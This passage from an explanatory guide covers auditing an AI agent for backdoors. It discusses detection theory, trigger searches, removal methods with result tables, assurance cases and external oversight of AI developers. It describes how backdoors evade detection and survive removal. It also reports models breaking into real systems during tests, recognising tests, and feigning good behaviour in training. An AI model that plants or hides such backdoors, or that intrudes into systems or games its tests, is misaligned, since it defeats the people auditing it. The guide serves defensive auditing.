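This is of limited help to the warehouse, because the inspector has no examples of triggers to learn from. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples with an automated trigger search. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to be present. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information, and for three to eight, about three times as many. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also used the planted reply, which an inspector may not know. The theorem covers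 working out the rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor.

Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who control more than the training examples, such as a firm that edits the weights directly. Rerunning the firm's fine-tuning would expose such an edit. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a check on training must also cover the random numbers used in training. The inspector should therefore supply the random seed, which determines those numbers, before the firm starts training.

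### A game between an attacker and a defender

An inspector may not need to judge the whole model if the harness can recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible by defining a game. It uses functions that answer yes or no, all from a class that both players know:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
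2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to decide which pair it is.

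The defender wins if it answers correctly or if the attacker broke the limit in step 3. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. A class is defendable if the defender has a method that nearly always wins against every attacker.

Step 2 favours the defender. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the original and backdoored functions look alike, and no method would work. A real attacker does choose the trigger, so a guarantee from the game doesn't carry over directly to the warehouse.

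For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Take rules of the form "send orders above X to a manager". For one order value, some rule answers yes and another answers no. For two values, no rule sends the smaller order to the manager but not the larger one, so the VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues proved that, until the defender does no better than guessing,

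chance of losing ≈ constant × VC dimension × ε

If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the function's output on one input in ten million, the defender wins more than 99% of the time. The defender trains new functions on the suspect function's outputs for small random samples of inputs. Most samples miss the few inputs where the backdoor changed the output, so most of the new functions behave like the original function. The defender then runs the new functions on the input in question and flags it if the majority output differs from the suspect function's.

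A large language model would have an enormous VC dimension, but a trigger can be rare enough to compensate. The general method's running time is a greater difficulty because it grows exponentially with input size. An efficient version exists for any class of functions that a program can learn quickly from examples.

Small decision trees are even easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the end of the branch the input reaches. About one random input in a billion reaches the end of a branch with 30 tests, so a backdoor that changes very few answers has to be at the end of a long branch. In a tree with 1,000 branches, an ordinary input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a branch that long. The defender runs the tree once and flags the input if it went through too many tests.

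Under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker who uses polynomial-size circuits. These circuits can perform almost any yes-or-no calculation that a computer can finish in reasonable time. Large neural networks can perform such calculations too, so no efficient method can protect all of them. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to the class as a whole, so a particular network may still be easy to defend. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, which compute in few successive steps.

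They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly because they worried that a model nobody had tampered with might behave well in training so that it could behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a model to a backdoored one. ARC acknowledges that the results are relevant to such models only as far as the analogy holds.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

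Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that no test can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

Suppose a model predicts the cost of shipping a parcel, and the true cost is 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilogram. The model is right except at 17 kilograms, where a backdoor makes it output zero. To price a 17-kilogram parcel, the warehouse runs the model on two other weights chosen at random, say 5 and 9 kilograms, and gets 13 and 21 euros. The straight line through those points gives the correct price of 37 euros at 17 kilograms. In case one of the random weights is also corrupted, the warehouse repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, all without learning whether the model has a backdoor.

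This works because the true costs lie on a straight line. The defender has to know something about the right answers but need not trust the model, beyond checking on random samples that it is usually accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for three families of true answers:

- **Linear functions**, as in the shipping example, with any number of input variables.
- **Polynomial functions**, which also allow powers and products of the variables.
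- **Fourier-heavy functions**, which include yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, and shallow decision trees.

The methods for linear and polynomial functions correct one answer at a time, while the method for Fourier-heavy functions produces a whole clean model. None of them needs access to the weights, but they assume a known input distribution, such as a uniform one.

The basic linear method can amplify small errors, so the model's usual error must be at least 20n times smaller than the error the user will accept, where n is the number of variables. With ten variables, a user who wants answers accurate to 1 euro needs a model that is usually accurate to half a cent. An improved version of the method amplifies errors less if the true data contain only harmless random noise.

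The attacker in this work may choose which input to corrupt, which fits the warehouse's situation better than a random trigger does. But choosing a supplier from a page of text isn't a linear function, and nobody has shown that it belongs to either of the other families. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same method would work for broader families that are common in real data. For now, the warehouse could use the idea only for a simple numerical model, such as one that estimates shipping costs.

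### Removal methods for language models

Practical methods for language models have no such guarantee, but some have done well in experiments. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. The defender trains the model to misbehave in response to a trigger the defender chooses, then trains it to behave properly in response to the same trigger. Backdoors with the same purpose tend to change the model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the planted backdoor can disable the unknown one too.

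They compared this with five other methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger, for three kinds of trigger planted in separate copies:

| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
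| Pruning (setting small adapter weights to zero) | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW (making neighbouring layers more consistent) | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR (training against simulated shifts in activity) | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR's 8% came with a large drop in the model's helpfulness score, from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left that score about the same. Each percentage comes from 99 requests in a single run, so the 1% is one request, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

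The dummy must have the same purpose as the unknown backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy that made the model insult users, removing it barely affected a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The warehouse would therefore need a dummy for each harm it has to guard against, such as ordering from an unapproved supplier or ignoring a stop request. Iwahana and colleagues suggest removing several dummies together but warn that this could require more resources and make the model less useful. They haven't tested the method against attackers who prepare for it.

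Li and colleagues searched for strings that made a model comply with harmful requests, then weakened the roughly 0.1% of its neurons that reacted most to those strings. This reduced the planted triggers' average success rate from 65% to 2.5% across five models and four kinds of attack. Seven other methods left average rates of 23% to 52%.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Ordinary safety training left a rate of 53% on one Llama model but only 1% to 3% on the Gemma and two Qwen models, where it did about as well as the new method. The new method left a rate of about 10% on the older Llama 2. The experiment also made the defender's task easier, because the search kept only strings that worked at least 90% as often as the planted trigger, and a real defender wouldn't know the trigger's success rate.

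In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) dilute the backdoor instead. They train a clean model on a small set of trusted examples, merge its weights with the suspect model's, and add harmless background information to each prompt. They report reductions of up to 98% in tests with five models and eight attacks. The 98% figure is their best result, so it isn't comparable with the averages above.

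### Measuring removal when the trigger is unknown

The researchers could measure these reductions because they had planted the triggers, but an inspector can test only triggers that somebody has found. Suppose the inspector finds a product code that produces bad orders in 80 of 100 trials before treatment and in none afterward. The code no longer triggers bad orders, but the test doesn't show whether a different trigger, such as a delivery date, still does, because none of the 100 orders contained it.

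Reducing a model's response to one trigger can also reduce its response to the other if both rely on the same part of the model. Li and colleagues found strings that were mostly gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, yet the treatment disabled both. Iwahana and colleagues planted three unknown backdoors and a dummy in one Llama model during training. Removing the dummy reduced the response to the three unknown triggers from 66–96% to at most 3%.

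But all the backdoors in those tests had the same purpose, and weakening one backdoor's response needn't weaken the others when their purposes differ. A defender who removed the insulting dummy backdoor and then tested its trigger would have concluded that the removal had succeeded, even though the other backdoor still worked. Training meant to remove a backdoor can also teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

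Practice backdoors can test a removal method as well as a detector, as long as the person applying the method doesn't know their triggers or purposes. If the method removes only some of them, the warehouse shouldn't rely on it. If it removes them all, it will probably work on similar backdoors, but an attacker may have used a kind that the testers didn't think to plant.

Because removal changes the weights, the inspector also has to repeat the stop-request tests on the treated model.

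Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a defender can always discard a suspect model and train a new one, so removing a backdoor is worthwhile only if it costs less than retraining. A warehouse can't afford to train a large model from scratch, but it can afford to fine-tune one. If the inspector distrusts the firm's work, the warehouse can go back to the developer's release and repeat the fine-tuning with checked examples. This discards anything the firm added to the weights, whether or not anyone found it. It doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the release, or if the checked examples contain poison that the inspector missed.

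## Writing the audit finding and keeping it valid

By now the inspector has drill logs, hashes, test results and scanner reports. The warehouse's managers want to know whether they can put the system into service and how long that answer will remain valid.

### What an assurance case contains

Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power often organise this kind of evidence in an assurance case. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument connecting the two, and the assumptions the argument depends on.

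An audit finding might claim that any red button stops every robot within three seconds. The evidence is 60 successful drills with full pallets and an inspection of each robot's power circuit. The argument is that the circuit cuts the motors' power without using the navigation computer, so the drill results should hold whatever the model outputs. This assumes robots never carry more or travel faster than they did in the drills. If a manager raises the speed limit, the drill logs no longer support the claim, even though they are still accurate.

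People tend to leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim because the link looks obvious, but writing it down can reveal that there is no link. For example, a supplier who offers a clean malware scan as evidence against backdoors would have to explain how the scan examined the model's weights, which malware scans don't do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, has eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that the company has considered enough of the ways a model could cause harm. The warehouse's inspector makes the same assumption when listing harmful outputs to test for, and should write it down too.

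### The completed case for the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse has repaired the faults that its earlier drills exposed. Nothing restarts the agent after a stop, and robots with full pallets now travel at no more than 1.2 metres per second, so they stop in 0.5 + 1.2/0.5 = 2.9 seconds. The case might then look like this (the results are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | Change that voids it |
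|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any red button stops every robot within 3 seconds | 60 drills with full pallets and no failures; inspection of the power circuits | The stop doesn't depend on the model; the failure rate is below about 5% | Rarer faults; parts that wear out between tests | Heavier loads, higher speeds, new robots or rewiring |
| The administrator can end all inference within 30 seconds, and nothing restarts it | Code review; 20 successful drills, each followed by a 24-hour watch | Every listed process ends and stays off for a day | Weekly jobs; machines missing from the list | A new server or scheduled job; wider permissions for the agent |
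| No order leaves after the purchasing manager suspends the account | Tests with old tokens; suppliers' order books | Suspension works at the suppliers tested | Orders already accepted; other suppliers | A new supplier, payment tool or login system |
| The model stops when staff ask it to | 3,000 requests in 1,000 recorded sessions, all obeyed | The failure rate in similar sessions is below about 0.12%, allowing for some similarity within sessions | New wordings; a model that obeys because it recognises the test | New weights, adapter or instructions |
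| The weights are the developer's release plus the documented fine-tuning | Matching hashes; an exact replay of the fine-tuning; spot checks of outputs | Nobody added anything undocumented after the release | A backdoor in the release or in the documented examples | Any change to the weights, including quantization |
| No catalogue code, alone or with a supplier name, makes the model order from an unapproved supplier | About 12 million combinations on each of three order forms | No such trigger works reliably on those forms | Dates, free text, and triggers that work only sometimes | New codes, suppliers, forms or weights |
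| A white-box scanner flags nothing | The scanner had found 18 of 20 practice backdoors and flagged none of 60 clean copies | Backdoors like the practice ones are less likely | Kinds of backdoor that nobody planted for practice | New weights or adapter |

The results for stop requests, catalogue codes and the scanner are valid only if the installed weights are the ones the inspector tested. The red-button result holds either way because it doesn't depend on the weights.

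The managers still need a recommendation, which the table doesn't include. The inspector might advise them to run the system for three months with a daily spending cap, accepting that the developer's release could contain a backdoor nobody found.

### An overstated finding and a defensible one

The same evidence could produce a much shorter report: "No backdoors found, system safe."

"No backdoors found" doesn't tell the reader what was searched, even if it is true. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the gap in August, while assembling records to share with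 an outside evaluator. A reader who knew only that the search had found three incidents would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

"System safe" is worse because it covers harms the inspector never tested for. For example, the inspection didn't check whether the robots' sensors detect a person kneeling in an aisle.

A defensible finding would be longer:

> On 20 November 2026, the warehouse's servers were running the model identified by the attached hashes. The red buttons stopped every robot within three seconds in all 60 drills. The administrator's stop command ended every listed model process within 30 seconds in all 20 drills, after the warehouse repaired a restart fault. The model obeyed all 3,000 test requests to stop. On the three forms tested, no catalogue code, alone or with a supplier name, led to an order from an unapproved supplier. A scanner that had found 18 of 20 practice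 backdoors flagged nothing. The inspector did not see the developer's training data. The tests cannot exclude a backdoor in the original release, a trigger outside the catalogue, or a backdoor that further fine-tuning would activate. This finding expires on 20 February 2027, or as soon as any change listed in the attached table occurs.

Another inspector can repeat this work, and perhaps dispute it, only if the finding includes the test settings as well as the results. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to document how they configured each test and to report the statistical uncertainty. The restart fault also belongs in the finding, even though the warehouse has fixed it, so that a later inspector knows where to look first.

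### Why several clean results don't multiply

Inspectors who use several methods may be tempted to multiply their error rates. Suppose each of three methods misses 20% of backdoors. If the misses are unrelated, all three will miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

so out of 100 backdoored models, fewer than one would get through.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 models have a backdoor that responds to a topic and quietly changes the supplier, while all three methods look for a fixed string with an obvious effect. Every method misses those 10. Each method still misses 20 models in total, so it misses 10 of the other 90, or one in nine. The number that all three miss is

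10 + 90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1

| Number of methods | Models missed by all, if misses are unrelated | Models missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 10.0 |

With the blind spot, three methods together miss about 13 times as many models as you would expect from multiplying their miss rates, and adding a fourth method of the same kind hardly helps. Each method on its own misses 20% of models in both columns, so nobody could tell from those rates which column applies.

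Without evidence about how much the methods' misses overlap, the inspector can claim only that the combined miss rate is no higher than that of the best single method, here 20%. Practice backdoors can provide some of that evidence. If two methods each miss 4 of 20, they would share 0.8 misses on average if their misses were unrelated. If they share all four, the second method caught nothing that the first missed.

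A method that fails for a different reason is more useful than another scanner. For example, replaying the fine-tuning doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, and an approved-supplier list in the harness works even if no one finds the backdoor.

The same problem occurs in searches with several stages. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further incident as serious as the four. But Claude reviewed only the flagged records, so it could not have caught an incident that the first scan missed.

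It can also affect arguments made in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and is unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, but each supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are unlikely to be wrong together. But the report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones could both be too reassuring.

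### When to inspect again

The warehouse should tell the inspector before making any of these changes:

- **New weights or a new adapter.** The inspector repeats every test of the model, even if the supplier calls the change a minor update.
- **New instructions for the model.** Stop requests and possible triggers need testing again.
- **Changed permissions.** The inspector checks whether the agent can now alter the stop path, and whether suspending its account still blocks every order.
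- **New tools.** If the agent gains a company payment card, for example, it can cause a new kind of harm, and the bank that issued the card becomes another switch owner.
- **Moved infrastructure.** If the warehouse moves the model to a rented data centre, its administrator may no longer control the power or the network. The drills and the checks on which model is running start again.

The inspector should also reopen the case after an incident, or when researchers publish a kind of backdoor that the tests would have missed. The expiry date covers changes that nobody reports and parts that wear out.

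METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, limits its findings in similar ways. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies and gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for misalignment risks, assessing a company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. The warehouse has the same reason to prefer regular inspections, since its system can change many times after the first one.

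### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

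The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. If a model is harmless mainly because it can't do much, the finding may stop being true as soon as a more capable model replaces it.

The reviewers also read examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression and no way to correct it.

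Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the company's reasoning much better than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR had far more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's own estimate. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version had a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of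 the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The warehouse's inspector should get the same disclosure right in writing before starting, because a supplier may want to keep its stop handler's code secret.

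### Who is to do the checking

California has gone further than Washington towards making outside checks compulsory. On 18 November 2026, the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations drawn up with four outside experts. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

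California's proposals would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, CalMatters reports. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would require the capability but not a test of it before an emergency. California would also license the organisations that verify developers' claims, and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or lacked expertise. These verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their findings unredacted, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

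State officials could also order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would take effect first.

None of this is law yet. California's legislators return on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

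Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related laws in September 2026 and then ordered officials to speed up their implementation, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them. A California Assembly committee analysis, written before SB 813 passed, describes a minimum standard based on the state's legal requirements and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceed that minimum.

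These laws fill part of a gap left by SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. ARI, a campaign group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to another California Assembly analysis.

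At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against.

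An auditor chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. California's report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access still depends on company policy and the arrangement falls far short of the independence required of bank examiners.

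SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

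METR's published work is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Besides the October criticism, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. The lack of a veto removes one way of suppressing a bad finding. But the objection about authority stands, because METR can't compel Anthropic to act on its criticism.

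In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR. California's proposal partly meets this objection because it would let regulators see the unredacted findings without requiring disclosure to competitors, though the public would still have to trust the regulators.

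The warehouse is far too small for any of these schemes, but its inspector could face the same soft pressure. An inspector who wants more work has a reason to be lenient if the supplier pays for the inspection and hopes to sell the same system to other warehouses. The warehouse could reduce that pressure by paying for the inspection itself and asking its insurer to choose the inspector.
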